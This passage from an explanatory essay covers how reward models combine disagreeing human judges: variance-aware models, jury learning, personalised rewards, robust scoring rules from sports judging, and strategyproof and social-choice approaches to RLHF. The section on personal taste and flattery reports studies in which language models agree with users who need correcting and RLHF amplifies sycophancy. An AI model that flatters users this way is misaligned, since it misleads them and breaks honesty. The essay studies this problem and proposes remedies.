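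Choosing a group deliberately is better, but the reward model may not learn that group's taste exactly. When Li and colleagues trained their story reward model on screenwriters' verdicts, the first stage used only the roughly 1,400 pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the screenwriter regardless of which story came first. The second stage used the remaining pairs, along with pairs labelled by AI judges. The resulting reward therefore combines the screenwriters' taste with whatever preferences the AI judges share.

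The right group of judges depends partly on what the policy is for. Screenwriters are an obvious choice for a screenwriting tool, but a worse one for bedtime stories. If the audience is the general public, it seems presumptuous to let 28 writers overrule its taste.

Hume offers a reason to listen to experts even then. He says some florid writing pleases at first but soon grows tiresome. The readers in these studies compared short passages, while someone who uses a chatbot every day may see the same clichés hundreds of times. If Hume is right, general readers should come to agree more with the writers as they read more of a policy's output. A developer could check this by asking the same readers to judge again after using the system for a month. If their preferences stayed the same, the case for training on the experts' taste instead would be much weaker.

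## Reward models that keep the disagreement

A reward model can predict how judges differ, so a developer can fit it before deciding whose taste to serve. This works only if the data still show the disagreement. If a dataset records a three-to-two split only as a win for the majority's choice, no later method can recover the two dissenting votes.

### A mean and a spread

The smallest change to a standard reward model is to have it predict two numbers for each output: the mean reward across judges, r, and the standard deviation of their rewards, s. A poem that every judge rates 7 and a poem that half rate 9 and half rate 5 then have the same r but a different s. A model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927 connects these numbers to comparisons:

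P(a over b) = Φ( (r_a − r_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the ratio into a probability. If the means are 2 and 1 and both spreads are 1, P is 0.76. If the means are 4 and 2 and both spreads are 2, P is still 0.76. Comparisons therefore can't show whether judges differ a little about outputs of similar quality or a lot about outputs of very different quality.

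Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, supply the missing information with "anchors", two labels that say whether a single output clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 5 and 8, and 84% of judges would put a poem above the low bar and 16% above the high one. On a normal curve, those shares mean that the bars lie one standard deviation below and above the mean, so the mean is 6.5 and the spread is 1.5. If the shares were 98% and 2%, the mean would still be 6.5 but the spread would be only 0.73. In general, with bars L and H,

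s = (H − L) / (z_L − z_H)  and  r = L + s × z_L

where z_L and z_H are the values at which Φ equals the two shares. Training minimises the error in predicting what share of judges prefers each output, plus a weighted error in predicting whether each output falls below both bars, between them or above both.

Fang and colleagues trained models on four datasets in which several judges made each comparison. A small model trained on one of them, MultiPref, had an accuracy on RewardBench of 71.7% with Bradley–Terry, 73.2% with a mean and a spread, and 78–82% with anchors. On another benchmark, PPE-P, the best anchored models gained only about two points when trained on two of the datasets, and two anchored models trained on MultiPref did worse than Bradley–Terry (56.3% and 58.2% against 59.3%).

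The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek's AI models, and the rival methods did not have them. Some of the gain may therefore come from the labelling models' existing ability to judge quality. A single scorer's label also doesn't show whether people disagree about an output, so a developer would need anchor labels from several people to measure differences in taste.

Even a correct mean and spread would describe the invented panel badly. After subtracting each judge's severity, the two camps give these average scores:

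| Judges | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7.7 | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| D, E | 4.9 | 7.1 | 8.5 |

X has a mean of 6.58 and a spread of 1.36, and Z has a mean of 6.78 and a spread of 1.38. Thurstone's formula gives a 46% chance that a judge prefers X to Z, although three of the five judges do. The formula assumes a bell curve of opinions around the mean, but this panel has two camps and nobody in between. The means and spreads also can't show that the judges who like X are the ones who dislike Z.

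### AI judges that report a share

Another approach is to train an AI judge to state what share of people would prefer one answer to another. Most datasets record only one person's choice for each pair, so the true share is unknown. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, get around this with a scoring rule. The AI judge reports a probability p that a person prefers answer B, and training compares it with one person's choice y, which is 1 for B and 0 for A. The judge then receives the reward

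1 − (p − y)²

This is the Brier rule, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If 60% of people prefer B, a report of 0.6 earns 0.76 on average, a report of 0.5 earns 0.75, and a report of 1 earns only 0.60. For a true share q, the average reward is

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when p equals q, so reporting the honest share always earns the most reward. If training rewarded the AI judge only for naming the person's choice, its best strategy would be to name the majority's favourite every time.

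The researchers compared two ways of using 50,000 judgments: supervised training on 5,000 pairs with ten judgments each, and reinforcement learning with the Brier rule on 50,000 pairs with one judgment each. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the mean squared error in the predicted share was 0.097 with the first and 0.076 with the second. This suggests that judging more pairs helps more than collecting more judgments per pair, though the training methods also differed.

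An error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points, so the AI judge could easily mistake a 60–40 split for near-consensus. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence gave an error of 0.084, which is not much worse. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated the people's judgments by playing randomly chosen personas, whose disagreements may differ from those of real readers.

An accurate share would still not show which judges disagree. On the invented panel, 60% prefer X to Y, 60% prefer Y to Z and 60% prefer X to Z. A developer can't tell from these figures alone whether the same three judges form the majority each time.

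### Modelling each judge

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a model that predicts the score each judge would give. The model combines numerical representations of the text, the judge, and the groups the judge belongs to, such as gender or political affiliation. It therefore needs a record of who gave each score, and several scores from each person.

The developer then describes a jury, for example twelve people of whom six are women. The program draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted scores within each, and reports the median of those averages. The median limits the effect on the result if the model is badly wrong about a few judges.

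Gordon and colleagues tested this on online comments that 17,280 people had scored for toxicity from 0 to 4, with each person scoring at least 20 comments. A pooled model's predictions of an individual's score were off by 0.90 points on average. The error fell to 0.81 with a model that used only people's demographic groups and to 0.61 with the full model, so information about the individual helped much more than demographics.

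Some of this improvement probably comes from accounting for how severely each person rates. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on the same dataset in which a simple offset for each person was enough to make predictions far more accurate. The drop from 0.90 to 0.61 may therefore overstate how much the model learned about what people value.

Jury Learning also asked 18 content moderators to design juries. The moderators chose more diverse juries than the dataset would have supplied, which changed 14% of the classifications. The experiment can't show which classifications were better.

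Later methods vary the design. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) uses different parts of the model for judgments from different demographic groups. The model matched or beat jury learning on every dataset, with the largest gains on safety ratings, where people agreed least. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters judges by how often they agree with each other, so a model can learn from like-minded judges when each has given few scores.

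*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) replaces the jury's average with a vote. Each juror's reward model ranks a set of candidate outputs, and a voting rule picks the winner. In a small test, Freedman simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries with hand-written moral priorities. Four voting rules all picked the same winner in seven of nine cases when the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three cases when the jury was mixed. The choice of voting rule seems to matter most when jurors disagree most, which is also when a developer would want a jury.

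All these models learn any stable difference between judges, including favouritism. If D prefers Z out of patriotism, a model of D will predict that preference, and a developer may preserve it as if it were taste.

One remedy is to fit the model with an input for whether the judge and the author share a nationality, then set that input to "no" when scoring new work. This can remove too much if compatriots also share a style. In the invented essay experiment, style accounted for 0.6 points of the national bonus and the author's label for 0.2, so the remedy should remove only the 0.2. With ordinary data, in which style and nationality go together, it could remove all 0.8, including the judges' legitimate preference for a style. The developer therefore needs some judgments made with swapped or hidden labels.

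With a model of each judge, developers can also see whose opinion decides a result. Gordon and colleagues can compute the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. If the invented panel votes between X and Z, replacing one of A, B and C with another judge like D is enough to reverse the result. A developer can then check the judges the result depends on. These remedies still need testing on panels with known favouritism. Freedman's simulated jurors, for instance, had different values but no favourites.

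### Inferring one person's taste

Jury learning predicts the scores of people in its training data, but a policy mostly serves people who have never judged anything for the developer. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe each person's reward as a weighted sum of features that everyone shares:

reward for person h = w_h1 × feature 1 + w_h2 × feature 2 + …

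Suppose one feature measures plainness and another measures imagery, and a poem scores 0.9 and 0.2 on them. A reader with weights of 2 and 0.5 gives it a reward of 1.9, while a reader with weights of −1 and 3 gives it −0.3. In practice, the model learns both the features and the weights from comparisons that record who made each one, without anyone naming the features. For a new reader, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, which takes far fewer comparisons than fitting a whole reward model.

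Barreto and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the model's error in training can differ from its error on new people. This limit approaches zero as the number of judges grows, but with a fixed number of judges it stays above zero however many comparisons each one makes. For a fixed budget, their result favours recruiting many people who each make a few comparisons.

The obvious difficulty is that a few comparisons say little about anyone's taste. In PRISM, the dataset on which Raj corrected judges' offsets, participants had only 5.7 conversations on average. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, respond by estimating a range of plausible tastes for each person instead of a single set of weights. The range is wide when the person has made few comparisons or inconsistent ones,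 and training gives less weight to uncertain predictions. Their method, VRF, predicted choices better than the pooled model and three earlier personal ones:

| Method | Accuracy on PRISM |
|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 60.1% |
| VPL | 59.2% |
| LoRe | 60.0% |
| PAL | 60.8% |
| VRF | 61.8% |

On real comparisons, VRF gained less than two points over the pooled model, which slightly outperformed two of the earlier methods. On simulated people with sharply different tastes, VRF reached 95.3% and the pooled model 90.4%. VRF can evidently recover differences in taste when they are large and consistent, but seldom from a handful of real comparisons.

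Raj handles scarce data similarly, by moving each judge's estimates toward the average. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tests a model that reads a user's history instead of comparisons. The model matched VPL on three datasets, as measured by word overlap with reference texts. A developer can also ask new users whether they prefer plain or ornate prose.

### What the policy should produce

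Once a reward model represents both camps on the invented panel, the developer has to decide what to do with it. Suppose the policy can produce only performances like X, Y and Z, and that a point means the same to every judge. The rules then give these average scores:

| Rule | Policy produces | A, B, C | D, E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons | Mostly X | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| Highest mean | Y | 7.2 | 7.1 |
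| Mean minus a penalty for spread | Y | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Protect the worse-off camp | Y | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Styles in proportion to support | X 60%, Z 40% | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| Let the user choose | X or Z | 7.7 | 8.5 |

(The first row gives the scores for X alone.)

Three rules select Y because it is a good compromise. Without Y, choosing the highest mean would select Z, with 6.8 against 6.6 for X, while a policy that protects the worse-off camp would produce X and Z about equally often, giving both camps an average of 6.7.

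Penalising spread is hardest to justify when the spread comes from taste. Suppose the policy discovers a performance W that A, B and C would score 9.5 and D and E would score 7.5. W has a mean of 8.7 and a spread of 0.98. If the developer subtracts twice the spread from the mean, W gets 6.7 and Y gets 7.1, so the policy chooses Y, the blander performance, even though every judge prefers W.

Fang and colleagues found that rewards with a larger penalty for spread selected better answers, but they judged the answers using another reward model, UltraRM-13b, which gives each answer a single number. The experiment therefore suggests that a large predicted spread can be a sign of unreliable rewards, but it provides little evidence about work that some people love and others dislike. A developer could penalise the reward model's uncertainty about an output without penalising disagreement between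 camps.

Protecting the worse-off camp avoids this problem, because the lowest camp average is 7.5 for W and 7.1 for Y. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this rule to RLHF. To group the judges, the method starts with several reward models, assigns each judge to the model that best predicts that judge's choices, refits each model to its assigned judges, and repeats. Then, at each step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest reward and changes the policy to raise that group's reward.

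In the MaxMin experiments, GPT-4 simulated judges with two opposed sets of preferences. When the majority had ten times as many judges as the minority, a pooled reward model predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's only 42.0%, which is worse than guessing. A policy trained on a pooled reward from such data beat the starting model in 55.1% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45.1% by the minority's. The MaxMin policy beat the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60.0% by the minority's. GPT-4 also judged these comparisons, using only 50 prompts, so the MaxMin policy's small gain for the majority could be chance.

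The rule needs a way to compare rewards between groups. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards would fit that group's comparisons equally well, but could change which group counts as worse off. A developer can set the average reward of the starting model's outputs to zero for each group, but the data don't determine that choice. The rule also protects a group of two as strongly as a group of two thousand, so if D and E are colluding, it protects their agreement.

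On this panel, producing styles in proportion to their support leaves both camps worse off than Y does, even though it looks fair. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. Always giving the majority's answer disappoints 49% of users every time, while giving the answers in proportion disappoints everyone about half the time. Proportional sampling makes more sense when users can ask for another version, because then they will probably see both styles.

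Letting the user choose does best, averaging 8.0 across the five judges, compared with 7.1 for Y. Barreto and colleagues show that choosing an answer after learning who the user is never does worse on average than choosing before, provided the model knows that user's preferences. With only a few comparisons, the policy may get those preferences wrong, and a compromise like Y is then safer.

### Personal taste and flattery

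A reward fitted to one person's choices can also teach the policy to flatter that person. The policy should write plain prose for a user who likes it, but it should not praise a user's weak poem just because the user would like praise.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 14 language models agreed with users who needed correcting. Putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised this rate by 6.97 percentage points. The profile was part of the prompt, so this is only indirect evidence about training on personal rewards.

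They also checked whether people favor answers that agree with the user in the first place. In three datasets, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Agreeing was often appropriate because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study diverse values. The Chatbot Arena figure is more worrying because personal rewards would also come from people judging answers to their own questions.

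Even a weak preference for agreement can grow in training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that flattery increases when flattering answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers. Personalisation can also make models more agreeable. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that user profiles often had this effect, but information about the user did not have it on OpenAI's GPT 5.1.

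A developer can reduce the risk by personalising only what the agreed standard leaves open:

reward = shared reward for accuracy and honest criticism + personal reward for style

If a user asks about a weak poem, the shared part of the reward model would reward pointing out the poem's faults, and the personal part would affect only how blunt the criticism is.

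## Rules for combining scores when a judge exaggerates

A reward model that represents each judge's taste still relies on judges to report that taste honestly. A judge who cares about the result may exaggerate instead, and how much this achieves depends on the rule that combines the panel's scores. Judged sports have used several:

- The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of judges.
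- The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest.
- The median is the middle score.
- Majority of ranks turns each judge's scores into a ranking and picks the performance with the best median rank. A performance that more than half the judges rank first always wins.

Olympic figure skating used to award gold by median rank, while diving and gymnastics used trimmed means. *Figure Skating Fairness*, a short note in favour of Rasch measurement, describes both as attempts to reduce the influence of any one judge.

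With honest scores, the invented panel gives these results:

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.58 | 7.14 | 6.78 | Y |
| Trimmed mean | 6.57 | 7.37 | 6.87 | Y |
| Median | 6.5 | 7.4 | 6.1 | Y |
| Median rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | X |

X wins on ranks because ranks, like comparisons, ignore how slightly A, B and C prefer it to Y.

### One judge exaggerates

Now suppose judge E wants Z to win. E thinks Y is worth 7.4 and Z 8.8, but reports 5.0 and 10. The other judges' scores stay the same.

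| Rule | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.58 | 6.66 | 7.02 | Z |
| Trimmed mean | 6.57 | 6.90 | 6.87 | Y |
| Median | 6.5 | 7.2 | 6.1 | Y |
| Median rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | X |

Under the mean, E gets the result E wanted. Under the trimmed mean, Y still beats Z, but only by 0.03 points. The trimmed mean drops E's 5.0 for Y as the lowest score, yet Y falls from 7.37 to 6.90, almost as far as under the mean. When E scored honestly, C's 6.0 was dropped as the lowest score and E's 7.4 counted. Now E's 5.0 is the lowest, so C's 6.0 counts in place of E's 7.4. If C had given Y 5.8 instead of 6.0, Z would have won.

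Raising Z to 10, however, did not change its trimmed mean, because E's honest score of 8.8 was already the highest and would have been dropped too. Trimming also limits the effect of more extreme scores. A score of 0 for Y would have lowered its mean to 5.66 but left its trimmed mean at 6.90.

### When the median makes honesty the best policy

Suppose each judge cares only about the final score of one performance and wants it as close as possible to some ideal value. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that taking the median of the judges' scores is then strategyproof, meaning that no judge can gain by reporting anything but their ideal value.

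For example, Y's honest scores are 6.0, 7.2, 7.4, 7.5 and 7.6, so the median is 7.4. C wants it to be 6.0. But C's score is already below the median, so lowering it to 0 would change nothing, and raising it above 7.4 would push the median further from 6.0. The same reasoning applies in reverse to A and B, who think 7.4 is too low. With the mean, C could bring Y's score to exactly 6.0 by reporting 0.3.

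The guarantee no longer holds when judges care about who wins. E wants Z to score more than Y, and doesn't particularly want Y to score 7.4. By reporting 5.0, E lowered Y's median from 7.4 to 7.2. This didn't change the winner here, but it would have made Z win if Z's median had been 7.3.

Judging several qualities at once creates the same opening. Suppose three judges weigh plainness and imagery as follows, and a policy has to write either a plain poem or one full of imagery:

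| Judge | Plainness | Imagery |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 1 |
| Q | 4 | 6 |
| R | 2 | 3 |

The median weights are 4 for plainness and 3 for imagery, so the policy writes plain poems. Q prefers imagery and can get it by reporting a weight of 0 for plainness, which lowers the plainness median to 2. Krumer and colleagues point out that most real preferences have several dimensions and that few panels use the median.

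Even where Moulin's theorem applies, a judge who can't gain by lying may not lose by it either. Under the median, E's 10 for Z doesn't change the combined score, so E has no reason to withdraw it. The exaggeration then remains in the individual scores if a developer later uses them for something else.

### Trimming in freeski halfpipe

Trimming might also change the marks judges give. Krumer and colleagues tested this in freeski halfpipe, which changed its scoring rule during the period they studied. Before the 2018/19 season, a run's score was the mean of five judges' marks. From that season on, there were six judges, occasionally seven, and officials dropped the highest and lowest marks.

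The researchers collected 29,383 marks for 5,305 runs at World Cups, World Championships and Olympic Games between the 2012/13 and 2023/24 seasons. They used the standard test for favouring compatriots, with an extra term for how the bonus changed after the new rule, and allowed each judge's severity to differ from season to season. The table shows the bonus in points out of 100:

| Competitions | Before trimming | With trimming | Change |
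|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.365 | 0.125 | −0.240 (not significant) |
| Men's finals | 0.635 | 0.105 | −0.530 (significant at 5%) |
| Women's finals | 0.477 | 0.468 | −0.009 (not significant) |

The estimated bonus fell by two-thirds overall, and it was clearly above zero only before the change. This doesn't establish that the bonus really fell, because the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.168, and the data are consistent with anything from a drop of 0.57 points to a rise of 0.09. The evidence of a drop is stronger for men's finals, but they are one of ten overlapping subgroups, and the bonus hardly changed in women's finals, where the stakes were just as high.

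A simpler count supports the same conclusion. Before the change, judges gave a compatriot the panel's highest mark in 28% of runs, compared with the 20% expected from an unbiased judge on a panel of five. After the change, the figures were 19.4% for men and 21.2% for women, compared with the 16.7% expected from an unbiased judge on a panel of six.

The larger panel might explain the fall in the bonus instead. If the sixth judge gave the same mark as the compatriot judge, the average of the other judges would move closer to that mark, and the measured bonus would shrink even though no judge had become more honest. Krumer and colleagues show that this could reduce the bonus by at most 20%, and conclude that trimming was the main cause of the 66% fall. However, the 66% estimate is so uncertain that the data would also fit a fall of 20%.

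Two other changes are harder to rule out. From about the 2019/20 season, an automatic alert warned the head judge when marks were unusually far apart, which could by itself have discouraged favouritism. The researchers note that the spread of marks didn't shrink after the alert began, but a bonus of a third of a point is too small to affect the spread much. The judges also changed. Of the 55 judges in the data, 29 judged before the new rule and 38 after it, so only 12 judged in both periods. Snowboard halfpipe has always used trimming, so comparing results with that event over the same years would help to show whether favouritism was declining anyway.

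If trimming did make judges more honest, embarrassment may have been the reason. A judge who only wants to help a compatriot should still give the highest mark, because it will be dropped in place of the next highest, which then counts toward the average. But the published results show the dropped marks crossed out, so everyone can see whose marks didn't count. An annotator who never learns which scores a developer discards wouldn't feel this embarrassment.

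### Laboratory experiments

Krumer and colleagues also describe two laboratory experiments in which participants with different ideal budgets for public projects voted on how to divide the money. Puppe and Rollmann (2021) found that significantly more people voted honestly under the median than under the mean. Louis and colleagues (2023) found that people misreported their ideals under every rule, but by less when the rule trimmed more.

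Both experiments support the idea that stronger trimming reduces exaggeration. But the participants were supposed to want different things and had no reputation as judges to protect, whereas sports judges are supposed to apply a common standard.

### What trimming throws away

Trimming can make the combined score less precise when no judge exaggerates. If five judges make independent errors that follow a bell curve, the variance of their median is about 43% higher than the variance of their mean, which is equivalent to losing about one and a half judges. Dropping only the highest and lowest scores raises the variance by about 13%, equivalent to losing a bit more than half a judge. Trimming becomes worthwhile if judges occasionally make very large mistakes, such as marking the wrong performance.

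Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, concluded that ski jumping trimmed scores too aggressively, and that figure skating's majority-of-ranks rule was worse because it discarded information and may have made it easier for judges to trade votes. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions*, Zitzewitz compares the outlying judge to a manager who has worked closely with an employee and has a strong opinion about promoting them. The manager may be biased, but may also know more than anyone else on the committee. Zitzewitz recommends correcting such an opinion for bias instead of ignoring it.

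This is consistent with the freeski result, because Krumer and colleagues measured only the judges' honesty. Trimming can make individual judges more honest and still make the panel's verdict less accurate if it discards more information than the added honesty provides.

After a scandal in 2002, figure skating tried counting only nine of the twelve judges' scores, chosen at random. An exaggerated score is as likely to be chosen as any other. Zitzewitz (2014) points out in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* that the average of nine scores picked at random is the average of all twelve plus a random number. If the twelve scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the random number has a standard deviation of 0.1, which is enough to decide a close contest.

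### Strategic answers in reward learning

Most paid annotators don't know how a developer will combine their answers and have nothing to gain from the result. But people who care how a chatbot talks about politics, for instance, might try to influence it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators become strategic once they understand the combining rule.

Comparisons limit exaggeration because a judge can only say which output is better, not by how much. But judges can still answer strategically. On the invented panel, honest comparisons give X the highest Bradley–Terry reward, which is the worst outcome for E. E's favourite, Z, can't win, so suppose E supports the compromise, as voters often do in elections, by falsely claiming to prefer Y to Z. Y then wins six of its ten comparisons, the same as X, so the two get equal rewards. With the same penalty as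 before (τ = 0.1), the policy now produces performances like X and Y about equally often, instead of X 93% of the time. By E's real scores, the average performance improves from 5.4 to 6.3.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked whether a training method could remove such incentives. They call a method strategyproof if a judge can never get a policy they like better by answering as if they had a different reward, whatever the other judges do. Existing methods are not strategyproof, including MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group.

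One of their examples has two judges and two possible outputs. To put it in terms of poems, judge 1 cares only about plainness and judge 2 only about imagery:

| | Plainness | Imagery |
|---|---|---|
| Poem a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Poem b | 0.75 | 0 |

When the judges are honest, poem a's total reward is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and poem b's is 0.75, so the policy writes poem a. If judge 1 pretends to hate imagery as much as they like plainness, poem a's total falls to 0.5 while poem b's stays at 0.75. The policy then writes poem b, which judge 1 actually prefers. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic judge can make one existing method produce an almost arbitrarily bad policy.

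### The price of strategyproofness

With k judges, any fully strategyproof method will provably achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average reward in some cases. For five judges, that limit is 20%.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about elections. According to the theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. A policy that always follows one judge may produce results the other four hate, and all five judges may find both outputs worthless if the policy always chooses between the same two.

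This is a worst case, and some reasonable assumptions avoid it. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each judge's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the policy can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Their algorithm then works in four steps:

1. Estimate each judge's weights separately from that judge's comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights for each judge, since the estimates are uncertain.
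3. Take the median across judges for each feature. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a set of possible medians.
4. Choose the policy whose reward is highest when calculated with the least favourable medians in that set.

If the policy can adjust each feature separately, the median works like a separate vote on each feature, and the trick that Q used to get poems full of imagery no longer works. Some incentive to misreport remains because the weights are only estimates. The gain from misreporting is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per judge, so quadrupling the comparisons halves this limit. The limit is higher if a judge's comparisons cover only a few of the things the policy might do.

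The assumption about features is hard to satisfy. A poem can't be both very short and very detailed, and whenever more of one quality means less of another, judges can again gain by misreporting. The method also needs more comparisons from each judge than many annotation projects collect.

### A strategyproof result for ordinary training

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove a seemingly opposite result, that ordinary pooled training becomes strategyproof as judges' choices become perfectly consistent, provided the trained system faces the same mix of questions as the judges did.

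The difference lies in how the trained system behaves. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a system that chooses between two options with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. On average, this has the same effect as picking a judge at random for each question and following that judge's answer. Judges then have no reason to lie, because a false answer matters only when the system follows it, and the judge then gets the option they like less.

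The result offers little protection when training pushes a policy hard toward the highest reward. A judge can then gain by changing which output has the highest reward, as E did by supporting Y.

### Choosing a rule by its properties

If no rule is perfect, a developer has to decide which properties matter most. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should make this decision openly, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. They show how much can depend on it with an example of 23 voters:

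| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three voting rules elect three different candidates from the same ballots. The Borda count elects C, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and then elects A by 12 votes to 11. The head-to-head majorities form a cycle, since A beats B 12–11, B beats C 13–10 and C beats A 15–8. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest of these majorities and elects B.

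Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences and decides between A and B only by how individuals rank A against B, it must be a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, checked reward learning against two such properties, or axioms:

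- Pareto optimality: if every judge prefers a to b, a gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if there is a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to express it, the rewards follow that ranking.

On the invented panel, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, so the second axiom requires the order X, Y, Z. Majority of ranks gives that order, while the mean, trimmed mean and median all put Y first. This counts against those three rules only if a slight preference should weigh as much as a strong one.

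Pareto optimality is much harder to reject, but Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry can violate both axioms when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. In their counterexample, two groups of judges disagree about almost everything, but all of them prefer one output to a near-copy of it. If the outputs are poems, the preferred one might have slightly less rhyme and slightly more imagery than the near-copy. The larger group prefers it for the imagery, and the smaller group, which dislikes rhyme, prefers it for having less. To fit all the other choices, the model may give rhyme a positive weight and imagery very little, and so rank the near-copy higher.

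Bradley–Terry always satisfies Pareto optimality if the model can give any output any reward and every pair gets equally many comparisons. Large neural networks come closer to that flexibility than models based on a short list of features, so the proof doesn't show that reward models in use often violate Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues also construct a rule that satisfies both axioms. It ranks outputs by how many others they beat by majority vote, as far as the reward model can express that ranking, and never overrules a unanimous preference.

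Resistance to exaggeration can itself conflict with Pareto optimality. Suppose three judges weigh rhyme, imagery and humour like this:

| Judge | Rhyme | Imagery | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Median | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A poem with one unit of each quality is worth 1 to every judge, and a poem with none of them is worth 0. All three judges prefer the first poem, but the median weights give it a reward of −3. Averaging the weights would preserve the judges' unanimous preference, but would also let any of them gain by exaggerating. A developer can avoid reversing unanimous preferences by taking the median of the judges' overall scores for each poem. If every judge scores one poem above another, the preferred poem also has the higher median.

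### How much average value a rule loses

Another approach is to measure how bad a rule's results can get. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. On the invented panel, Y has the highest mean, so a rule that picks X loses a factor of 7.14 / 6.58, or about 1.09, but the loss in the worst case can be far larger.

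The results depend on β, which measures how reliably people choose the output they value more. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 in some cases. Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It trains a policy, without a reward model, to do as well as possible in comparisons against any rival policy. Standard RLHF has a distortion of at least about β, and this distortion can grow exponentially with β when the policy must stay close to its starting model.

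These results assume honest answers, so a method with low distortion may lose its advantage if people learn to exploit it. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) derives similar limits for other voting rules but leaves strategic voters to future work.

Gordon and Truchon (2007), in *Social Choice, Optimal Inference and Figure Skating*, instead treat the choice of rule as a statistical problem. They assume that the skaters have a true order, which each judge observes with some error. This approach suits a sport with a detailed rule book better than it suits matters of taste.

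### When the outlier is honest

All the robust rules reduce the influence of unusual opinions, whether or not they are sincere. Suppose D and E honestly love Z. Its median is 6.1, the third-highest of its five scores, and would stay 6.1 whether D and E both gave it 10 or both gave it 6.2. The mean would be 7.32 in the first case and 5.80 in the second. A policy trained on the median would gain no reward by making Z better for D and E, and would lose none by making it worse for them, as long as both still scored it at least 6.1.

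Trimming one score from each end discards less here, because it drops only one of the two. It still drops the score of a judge who is alone in an extreme opinion, such as the only one who noticed a fault.

Wojtowicz and colleagues found that following a randomly chosen judge, which is strategyproof in their setting, can lose almost all of the achievable average value when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. They then calculated the loss for real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. The loss was limited in all four cases because the data did not contain such a lopsided split. Even so, some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers would have been worse off than if the system had chosen at random.

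A developer can instead maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. But people can then gain by overstating how bad an outcome is. MaxMin-RLHF works on the same principle, and Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that it, among other methods, is open to manipulation.

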